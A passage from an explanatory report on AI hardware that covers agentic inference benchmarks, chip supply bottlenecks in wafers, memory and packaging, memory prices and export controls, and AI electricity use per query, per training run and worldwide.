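Much of that probably comes from memory capacity. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, and a model of Kimi K2.6's size takes up 500, leaving 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' KV caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,000 gigabytes and also needs only one copy of the model, which leaves 271 per chip, or 15 times as much. The GB300 also reads its memory 2.4 times as fast. The advantage would be much smaller with a small model that left plenty of room on the H100s.

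Part of the gain comes from the rack. The index rates a GB300 in a rack of 72 at about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. The larger group can spread one copy of the model across more chips, which exchange results over fast links.

These differences help explain why, in the year that Li studied, the world's agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Buyers were replacing servers of older chips with racks that had far more memory. Some of this growth is a one-time gain, because an operator can switch from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 only once, though larger groups may follow.

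The index is a model, so it needs checking against real machines. AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark built from recorded coding sessions, replays them with their original timing on more than 1,000 chips, varying how many sessions run at once. It compares output with cost and with how long users wait. Quilici and colleagues found that B300s gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as H100s on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. By Li's figures, a B300 in a server of eight should have about 13 times an H100's capacity. The two numbers are only loosely comparable, because one is per dollar and the other per chip, and the models differ, but both are far above the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds.

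*GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports another SemiAnalysis test, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which the GB300 rack produced up to 2.31 times as much output per dollar as the GB200 rack. Its specifications suggested a maximum of 1.25 times, since it cost 20% more per hour and had at most 50% more of anything that should limit its speed. It exceeded that because its larger memory allowed a more efficient arrangement of the model that didn't fit on the GB200 rack.

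Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary eight-chip servers beat racks on cost for MiniMax M3, a smaller model, partly because the software that directed requests to the right chips couldn't keep up. Software also changed the ranking of manufacturers. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, roughly matched the B200 in performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when improvements to a popular open-source program put the B200 ahead with no change to either chip.

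Amazon submitted its first AgentX results for Trainium3 in late November. The chip delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, according to preview figures reported in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Nvidia system started answering sooner and that the test used a cost of $1.05 per Trainium3 chip. If that is an hourly cost, like the $2.65 SemiAnalysis used for the GB300, the lower price would account for the whole advantage in performance per dollar.

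**Rubin.** Nvidia claims much larger gains for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In the Nvidia blog post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) says that a Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as much text per megawatt as a GB300 rack, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia ran the tests itself, using the AgentX sessions and DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the tests when the post appeared in August 2026.

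The words "up to" are important in such claims. Nvidia has announced a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, less than three times the GB300's, so a thirtyfold gain can hardly apply to every use. A large ratio is easiest to get by comparing the machines at an answering speed that the older one can barely reach, because it serves very few users at that speed.

NVIDIA (2026) also claims the lead in agentic inference on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The published results vary widely with the number of simultaneous requests. With 1,536 requests, a Rubin system generated about 49,000 tokens a second in total, but each user got only 32 a second, and a tenth of users waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and most answers began within a fifth of a second, but total output was only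 about 800 tokens a second.

Nexithon argues that buyers should look at goodput, the number of requests a system completes each second within set time limits. Total output can keep rising after goodput has started to fall, because the system accepts more requests than it can answer on time. Goodput can improve without new chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on eight B300s. Keeping caches on shared flash drives, instead of only in the chips' memory, raised output 3.7-fold, and the share of requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an incentive to choose a favourable case, but some improvement isn't surprising, because keeping caches avoids the known waste of recomputing old text.

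### Other kinds of chip

If reading memory is the main problem, a chip could keep the whole model in SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. Groq makes chips that have only SRAM. Cerebras turns an entire silicon wafer, which would normally yield dozens of large chips, into a single processor with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Its memory bandwidth is about 6,000 times that of an H100.

The drawback is limited capacity. A Groq chip holds 0.23 gigabytes, so storing Kimi's 500 gigabytes of parameters would take more than 2,000 of them, or 12 Cerebras wafers, even without any caches. Better manufacturing won't help much, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. The memory cells on one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes are the same size as on its 5-nanometre process.

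*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with GPUs and several other chips, running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for very few users at a time. Cerebras took 23% as long per token as the H100, Groq 30%, and the SN-40 from SambaNova, another chip company, 49%. These gains matter to anyone who needs quick answers. But Cerebras was only 4.4 times as fast as the H100 despite having 6,000 times the memory bandwidth, so once memory is no longer the obstacle, something else soon limits speed, such as delays in passing results from one layer to the next.

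For larger models and more users, Golden and colleagues used calculations instead of measurements. With Llama 3.1 70B and long texts, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small groups of users. For larger groups, the H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e and the SN-40 did better. Groq was in the leading group for generating text only when the calculation left out communication among its hundreds of chips.

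The specialised machines also have to be kept busy to be efficient. An idle GPU uses about 20% of its maximum power, a SambaNova machine 40% and a Cerebras machine 80%. Golden and colleagues estimate that the Cerebras machine has to be busy at least 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s.

Software was the bigger obstacle in practice. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Preparing a model for Groq could take over an hour each time. That is too slow for a researcher who changes the design every day, though acceptable for an operator who serves one popular model for months.

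The comparison has weaknesses. The Groq and SN-40 speeds came from the companies' online services, where customers can't see how much hardware is used to produce an answer. The newest GPUs included were the H100 and MI300X; Blackwell's larger memory and racks would improve the GPU results under heavy traffic. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), from a group of British universities, covers Cerebras and another newcomer, Tenstorrent, alongside GPUs, and similarly found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

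Nvidia now seems to want both SRAM chips and GPUs. Its Rubin platform includes a Groq chip, according to Koparkar. SRAM chips could generate answers for users who need them quickly while GPUs process prompts and serve everyone else, but software would have to coordinate another set of machines.

### How far silicon can go

Physics limits how little energy a calculation can use. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Real transistors use far more, because a signal with so little energy would be lost in random electrical noise.

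In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient ordinary silicon technology, known as CMOS, could become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, to charge the wires between them and to make up for leakage. Their central estimate was a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

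The GB300 is rated at 15,000 trillion operations a second at 1,400 watts, or about 10^13 operations per joule. That is some 440 times below the physical limit, so the remaining room for improvement depends a good deal on how one rates today's chips. At 30 to 40% a year, chips would need roughly 18 to 23 years to close a gap of that size, so the limit is unlikely to slow them in the next decade. Losing the easy gains from tensor cores and shorter numbers could slow them much sooner, because further improvement would depend more on transistors and wires.

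Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, and chips cooled far below room temperature could in principle go beyond the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to read separate memory. High-bandwidth memory uses about 4 trillionths of a joule per bit, so a GB300 reading at full speed uses around 250 watts for memory reads alone. More efficient arithmetic would not reduce this.

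## Making the chips: wafers, memory and packaging

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Its January estimate of 3.3-fold a year overstates the current pace because it covers the period since 2022, including the fast early growth.

Manufacturers couldn't meet demand because only a few companies make the essential parts, they had spent cautiously in 2023 and 2024, and a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. By late 2026 processors and memory were both scarce, and phone and computer makers were also struggling to get memory.

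### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but rely on other companies to make them. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the part of the chip that does the calculating, and usually joins it to memory from another supplier. In its model of chip supply, Epoch AI assumes TSMC makes the calculating part about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packages it with the memory about eight weeks before. Designers can therefore get chips within months if they have reserved capacity, but may otherwise have to wait for a new factory.

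A chip starts as part of a silicon disc called a wafer, on which the factory builds dozens of patterned layers. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto the wafer, and other machines then etch material away or add more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs around $200 million, and ASML makes only a few dozen a year.

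ASML announced in July 2026 that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028, according to an analyst on TSMC's earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC said on the call that it expected no bottlenecks in its own expansion because it plans with its machine suppliers well in advance, although it was paying higher prices. By October, TSMC was calling the supply of machines tight, as Zhang (张) reports in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the next quarter's call.

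ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, print finer lines than the older type but cover only half the area in one exposure. A processor as large as the H100 wouldn't fit, so the manufacturer would have to print it in two halves and line them up exactly. TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA machines until 2030, so until then its growth depends on the older ones.

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, which hold the parts of chips that do the calculating. A new factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July that developing a new manufacturing process, building the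 capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

The industry names its processes by a length in nanometres, which no longer matches any real dimension on the chip. The 3-nanometre process makes Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7, and TSMC is building four more fabs for it. In October 2026, Zhang reports, the company gave these starting dates:

- a fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
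- a fab in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027
- another fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028
- a fab in Japan in 2028

The Arizona building was already complete and TSMC was installing the machines, so even a finished building can be most of a year away from production. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but this expansion is an exception.

In the meantime, TSMC is getting more out of its existing fabs by converting machines from the 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre one and shifting work between processes. According to CNAS, its 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at close to 100%, sometimes more, from late that year. A line can exceed its planned capacity for a while if the operator delays maintenance.

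High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made in different factories from logic chips. Each stack contains chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. New memory fabs, like logic fabs, take years to build. HBM also uses a little of the logic supply, because some stacks sit on a base layer cut from a logic wafer.

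The last big step is packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS method (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), machines mount the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS. Packaging capacity has been quicker to add than wafer capacity. Epoch AI collected industry estimates that put CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase.

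### How the bottleneck moved

In 2023 the main constraint on AI chips was packaging. CoWoS had been a small specialty business, and TSMC couldn't expand it fast enough when orders surged after the release of ChatGPT. Packaging was still scarce two years later, and so was HBM. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply went into the chips of the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, in 2025:

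| Part | World supply for 2025 chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Advanced logic (3 to 5 nanometres) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025, because AI chip designers already used nearly all of the available packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They couldn't get much more by outbidding other buyers, so they had to wait for manufacturers to expand. They had more room to outbid others for advanced logic wafers, most of which still went to other products, such as phones.

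Epoch AI made these estimates indirectly, inferring the number of AI chips from the designers' revenue and the number of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and estimated prices. It also left out chips that Google and Amazon had in production or storage, which makes their share look slightly too small. These limitations could not plausibly explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

Yet within months, logic wafers were among the scarcest parts. CNAS found in May 2026 that wafers and memory were the tightest constraints, while packaging had become "tight but easing", a phrase it took from SemiAnalysis. TSMC had reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips. In late 2025 Wei had said demand for advanced wafers was about three times what TSMC could make.

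A 12% share gave so little protection partly because AI chips were moving to a new process. Nvidia's 2025 chips used the 5-nanometre family, but the newest designs need 3-nanometre wafers, which Apple and other phone companies also want. The 3-nanometre process brought in only 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so AI companies were competing for only part of the advanced supply. Long-term contracts cover much of the 3-nanometre supply. TSMC also keeps capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

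The share was also likely to rise quickly. A GB300 does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but uses about twice the silicon, so computing capacity per unit area of silicon rose by only about 25% in three years, or 8% a year. At that rate, selling 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before takes about 2.3 times as many wafers.

An analyst on the July call quoted a TSMC chart showing 3- and 5-nanometre capacity growing about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. If AI chips' demand for wafers grew 2.3-fold a year and supply grew 25%, AI chips' share of the wafers would rise from 12% in 2025 to about 22% in 2026, 41% in 2027 and 77% in 2028. This projection is too pessimistic, because the H100 and GB300 use closely related processes and 3-nanometre chips should fit more computing into the same area. Wei said that TSMC now plans more capacity than the chart showed. Even so, AI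 companies can't keep taking wafers from phone makers for long.

The 12% also leaves out other chips that AI data centres need, such as the CPUs that run agents' tools and the chips that direct network traffic. TSMC makes most of these too, often with the same advanced processes. Its high-performance computing business, which includes all these chips as well as processors for personal computers, brought in 66% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

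**Packaging tightened again.** In July, two months after the CNAS report, Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, because more packaging anywhere would let customers buy more TSMC wafers. CNAS had noted that analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of CoWoS capacity.

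The two accounts are compatible if demand for packaging picked up again after the spring. Packages are also getting bigger. By October TSMC was making packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and developing packages with 14 times that area. One exposure covers up to 858 square millimetres, so a standard wafer has room for at most 16 of the current packages and five of the future ones. Growth in wafers per month therefore overstates growth in the supply of finished chips.

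Logic chips were still in short supply at the end of the year. On 23 November 2026 Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that the industry was still growing, and DIGITIMES' *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) reports that demand for advanced capacity still exceeded supply. Taiwan's premier had called the meeting where Hou spoke to shore up confidence during market doubts about AI, so some optimism was to be expected. Smaller items had also run short, including chip-testing machines and the simple chips that manage power in AI servers.

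By December, the clearest shortages were of wafers and memory, followed closely by packaging and lithography machines. Electricity had been the more common limit on new data centres in 2024 and 2025. Shortages still differ between companies, depending on what each has reserved.

### Why manufacturers held back

Spending on AI chips soared soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But TSMC and the major memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS. Since a fab takes two to four years to build, those decisions largely determined how many chips the world could make in 2026.

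The chip manufacturers had recently lost money by expanding during a boom. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled their chip orders because they expected a slump. When sales recovered, the chip manufacturers had already given the capacity to other customers. Carmakers left nearly finished vehicles in parking lots because they lacked chips worth a few dollars, and they lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Customers then placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough chips. The chip manufacturers expanded to meet those orders, many of which turned out not to reflect real demand.

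Memory companies have been through many cycles of shortage and oversupply. Demand can change in months, but adding supply takes years. A shortage raises prices and every company starts building, but the new factories tend to open together after demand has slowed. More than 20 significant companies made computer memory in the 1990s, and repeated busts reduced them to three. Those three were losing money on memory in 2023, which made it hard to ask shareholders to fund new factories.

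TSMC has a similar problem with its customers' forecasts. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI companies each sincerely expect to win half the market, their orders add up to one and a half times the market. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand. It tracks the construction of its customers' data centres, and by October it had sent people to the United States to check on buildings and power.

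TSMC also has less to lose from building too few fabs than its customers do. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and customers it turns away have few other places to go. An empty fab would be a large loss for TSMC, while a shortage mostly makes customers wait. A JPMorgan analyst suggested on the July call that a long shortage might still hurt the company by giving buyers a reason to support competitors.

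Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives to TSMC. Elon Musk's companies are also planning a chip factory, called Terafab. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there was no shortcut, because a customer needs about five years to learn a supplier's technology, test its own designs and prepare production. TSMC has since discussed using Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory.

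Investment is now rising fast. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Between 70% and 80% of the money goes to advanced processes. Some of the increase covers higher machine prices, but most of it seems to be real expansion. Zhang reports that nearly 20 fabs are under construction worldwide and that analysts, on average, forecast spending of $75 billion in 2027. TSMC also expects to more than double the annual capacity of its newest process, 2-nanometre, in 2027.

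TSMC's overall capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박 2026). That average includes older processes, for which demand is mostly weak. TSMC plans to put most new capacity into advanced processes.

### How AI crowded out other memory

A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, partly because each chip in the stack needs room for vertical connections to the others. Stacking also wastes chips, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 1% chance of a fault, about 11% of stacks would fail.

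Suppose a manufacturer makes only ordinary DRAM and then moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM. Its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20%. The wafers it moved now produce only a third or a quarter as many gigabytes as before, or 5 to 7% of the factory's original output. The factory's total memory output therefore falls by 13 to 15%.

The 278 gigabytes of HBM in one GB300 take up wafer area that could have produced roughly 830 to 1,110 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 100 to 140 phones with 8 gigabytes of memory each. The wafers used for HBM in the 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could have supplied memory for about 160 million to 210 million such phones, more than a tenth of the world's annual phone sales.

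For the same reason, new factories add less memory than their size suggests. A manufacturer that makes 10% more wafers and uses all the extra ones for HBM increases its total memory output by only about 3%. Manufacturers used to get more memory from each wafer every year by shrinking the cells that store data, but CNAS notes that this progress has largely stalled over the past decade.

AI data centres also need a lot of ordinary DRAM for their servers, and flash memory for storage. AI now accounts for most DRAM demand. In 2025, prices rose more than 600% for some types of DRAM and more than 300% for flash.

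The rise continued in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, 369% more than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%. These estimates, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, imply that the average price was about four and a half times as high as a year before. The manufacturers have kept much of that revenue. Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin.

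TrendForce, another research firm, expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise a further 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter and flash prices to rise 15 to 20%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce also forecast that HBM4, the newest type of HBM, would cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) that Nvidia has announced for a Rubin chip would cost about $7,000 to $13,000.

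**Phones and computers.** Makers of consumer electronics compete with AI companies for the same DRAM but can't pass on the cost as easily. CNAS cites industry forecasts that the memory shortage and higher prices would shrink the global PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇 2026) reports, citing TrendForce's research, that phone production was still falling in the fourth quarter as manufacturers ran out of memory they had bought at lower prices. Memory makers were still moving production from phones to servers, which pay better.

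PC makers kept buying memory despite weak sales because they expected 2027 to be worse. The supply of memory for PCs could fall next year as manufacturers move more production to server memory. Some PC brands considered going back to an older type of graphics memory to save money, but its suppliers were phasing it out.

The cloud companies are short of server memory too. Meta extended the planned life of some older data centres because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, TrendForce expected memory to make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and their total spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

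If spending in 2025 is set at 100, these forecasts imply 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would take 93 in 2026 and 202 in 2027, so the amount left for processors, buildings and everything else would fall from 105 to 95. That fall is hard to reconcile with TSMC's growing orders for 2027, so the forecast that memory will take 68% of spending that year is probably too high. Even if the share were much smaller, a good part of the cloud companies' extra spending would go on higher prices for the same memory.

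### Export controls and China

The shortage has also changed the argument over selling chips to China. The United States has restricted exports of leading AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and later added HBM. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines there. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, therefore prints its most advanced chips with older machines, which need several exposures for a fine layer. This takes longer and ruins more chips. The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT entered the HBM business years after the Korean companies.

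China therefore has a largely separate supply chain, and CNAS judges that the country lacks both the number and the quality of AI chips it needs. Chinese companies can make up part of the shortfall by importing chips legally or smuggling them. A US rule allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if the exporter certifies that the sales won't take capacity away from American customers.

CNAS argues that no exporter could credibly promise this, because the H200 needs the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging as newer chips. There is some evidence of a direct trade-off. When uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales in March 2026, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, which American companies had already ordered.

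For logic wafers the trade-off isn't exact, because the H200 and Rubin use different processes and TSMC can convert only some of its machines. The trade-off is clearer for memory, since two H200s contain about as much HBM as one GB300 and do four-fifths as much 8-bit arithmetic. If HBM limited production, the memory in every two H200s sold to China could have supplied nearly one GB300 for another buyer.

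Supporters of limited sales reply that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and slow down China's own chip industry. CNAS doubts this, because the Chinese government is already investing billions in domestic chips whether or not imports are available. It wants tighter controls, including a list of approved buyers for HBM. Only a handful of companies have a legitimate use for raw HBM, so the list would be easier to enforce than one for finished chips.

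### When the shortage might end

Forecasts for the supply of logic wafers worsened during 2026. In April TSMC said that supply could meet demand in 2027 at the earliest. In June its CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that this would take "a long time" (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*).

Reports of the October call disagree. Park writes that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*, reports that Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded. Either way, TSMC no longer seemed to expect the shortage to end in 2027.

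The International Energy Agency expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to last at least until the end of 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said it could continue until 2030. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) includes two research firms' forecasts of ordinary DRAM prices in November.

| Forecaster | Date | Subject | Forecast |
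|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | April 2026 | logic wafers | supply meets demand in 2027 at the earliest |
| TSMC | October 2026 | logic wafers | tighter in 2027, or too uncertain to say |
| IEA | 2026 | HBM | short until at least the end of 2027 |
| SK Hynix | by May 2026 | memory | could be short until 2030 |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | DRAM prices | rising 0 to 5% a quarter by late 2027 |
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | DRAM prices | stable from around mid-2027 |

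TrendForce's quarterly forecasts add up to a rise in memory prices of between 8 and 31% during 2027, on top of the increases of 2025 and 2026. If prices then settled at several times their old level, that would only mean that enough buyers had given up. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites unnamed industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. Total output seems unlikely to fall that much, because manufacturers have every reason to run their factories at full capacity. The figure may instead describe the supply left for ordinary customers.

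SK Hynix benefits if customers expect a long shortage, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. The IEA has no such interest, and its date fits the construction schedules better. Most of TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs start production between mid-2027 and 2028, and each needs time to reach full output. The shortage therefore seems unlikely to ease much before 2028, but it would last until 2030 only if demand kept exceeding supply despite a very large expansion in capacity.

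*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk of overcapacity in memory. The conditions that led to earlier gluts are present again. Profits are very high, all the manufacturers are expanding, and customers have a reason to order more than they need. Most of the factories started in 2026 will open between 2028 and 2030, and nobody knows how much AI companies will be able to spend then.

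HBM could make a downturn in memory steeper. If a manufacturer with a fifth of its wafers in HBM lost those orders and switched the wafers to ordinary DRAM, its DRAM output would rise by a quarter without any new factory. Phone and PC makers would buy some of it as prices fell, but some of their customers will have just bought a device or decided to keep an old one for longer.

There are also reasons to expect a milder outcome than in past cycles. The three remaining memory companies are warier than the twenty or more that competed in the 1990s, and long contracts protect some of their sales. AI companies could also use much more memory if it were cheaper, since memory limits how many agents a chip can serve. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

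A glut would make AI computing cheaper for a few years, at the manufacturers' expense. They would probably respond by cutting investment, as they did in 2023, and there would again be too few factories when demand next surged.

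## How much electricity AI uses

A short question to a chatbot uses about a third of a watt-hour (Wh), roughly what a microwave oven uses in a second. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Those that specialise in AI used a third of that, very little of it on short questions.

### One request

A chatbot's reply takes about 10^14 FLOP. An H100 drawing 700 watts could do that in a tenth of a second at its full 16-bit speed, using roughly 0.02 Wh. Chips run well below full speed when generating text, and at a tenth of full speed the reply would use roughly 0.2 Wh.

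Google reports in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept in reserve used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh. A narrower method, like those used before, gave only 0.10 Wh for the same kind of prompt.

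OpenAI has published much less. In a June 2025 blog post quoted by Willison (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Altman did not say how the figure was calculated, and Mytton objected in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* that the statement left out a lot. An average is higher than a median when a few requests use much more electricity than the rest, so the gap between the two companies' figures may not mean that ChatGPT is less efficient.

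Epoch AI independently estimated that a typical ChatGPT query in 2025 used about 0.3 Wh. In July 2026 Ostrovsky estimated that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot used 0.6 Wh, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the higher figure isn't evidence that answering a question now takes more energy. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such prompts a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

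Queries with longer inputs use much more electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of 2.5 Wh for a query with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000.

Agents and reasoning models use far more electricity than a simple chat. The IEA (2026) estimated the energy used by several kinds of request in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, counting only the GPUs. Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the figure for the whole data centre could be up to twice as high.

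| Kind of request | GPUs only | Whole data centre, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Text, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh | 0.1 Wh |
| Text, large model | 0.31 Wh | 0.6 Wh |
| Agent without reasoning | 1.1 Wh | 2.3 Wh |
| Single answer with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | 15 Wh |
| Agent with reasoning | 50 Wh | 100 Wh |

The IEA estimated the 50 Wh by taking benchmark results for one open model with 70 billion parameters and scaling them up to a task in which the agent calls the model four to six times. The benchmark is meant to compare models under equal conditions, not to reproduce an efficient commercial service, which can use much less energy. For example, an H200 running a model of this size for one person would use about 28 Wh to write 10,000 tokens. If 27 people shared the chip, each person's 10,000 tokens would take about 2 Wh.

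However, four to six calls is a small job for a coding agent, which may need 20 to 30 and often rereads more than 100,000 tokens on each call. The IEA's figure is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate, but a real task could use a tenth as much or several times more.

Ritchie calculates that a heavy user who gave an agent 24 tasks a day, at 100 watt-hours each, would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. That is about as much as one cycle of a tumble dryer, or around 7% of US electricity use per person.

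### One training run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, or 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh). The calculation has four steps:

1. The run used 246 million hours of H100 time at up to 700 watts per chip, which makes 172 gigawatt-hours.
2. The servers' other parts and the network roughly double that, to 350.
3. Cooling and power conversion add a fifth, for a total of 420.
4. Chips in training draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average, which brings the total down to about 310.

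The number of chip-hours is the weakest input, because it rests on the same vague statements as the estimate of the run's FLOP.

Ostrovsky compares the run to a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans, counting all energy, including petrol and heating fuel. Epoch AI divided total US energy use by 340 million people, which gives about 81,000 kilowatt-hours each. Americans use only about 12,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity each, even counting offices and factories, so the run took as much electricity as a town of about 25,000 people uses in a year. The national energy total also includes heat that power stations waste, while the 310 gigawatt-hours doesn't, so the comparison with a town of 4,000 understates the run's energy use.

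The same electricity would be enough to answer about a trillion short questions at 0.3 Wh each. That is more than ChatGPT would receive in a year at its mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion prompts a day. Yet the run used only about 0.2% of the electricity that AI data centres used that year. Research as a whole uses a larger share because it also includes experiments.

### The world total

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Those that mainly run AI used about 155 TWh, or 0.5%, which is an average of 18 gigawatts. Their consumption grew by 50% that year. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* gives growth of 17% for all data centres and 3% for total electricity demand.

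It isn't clear what used the 155 TWh. The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at a generous 1 Wh each. That is about 2% of the AI total. Agents probably don't account for the rest in 2025 either. At 100 Wh per task, using 155 TWh would have taken more than 4 billion agent tasks a day.

Ritchie thinks AI that people hardly notice, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising and translation, may use the most electricity. Research, video generation and business use must also account for some of the total. The IEA estimates that total from the number of servers, not by adding up queries, so the estimate doesn't depend on knowing how much each use consumes. But without a breakdown from the companies, it is hard to predict how demand will change as people switch from chatbots to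 agents.

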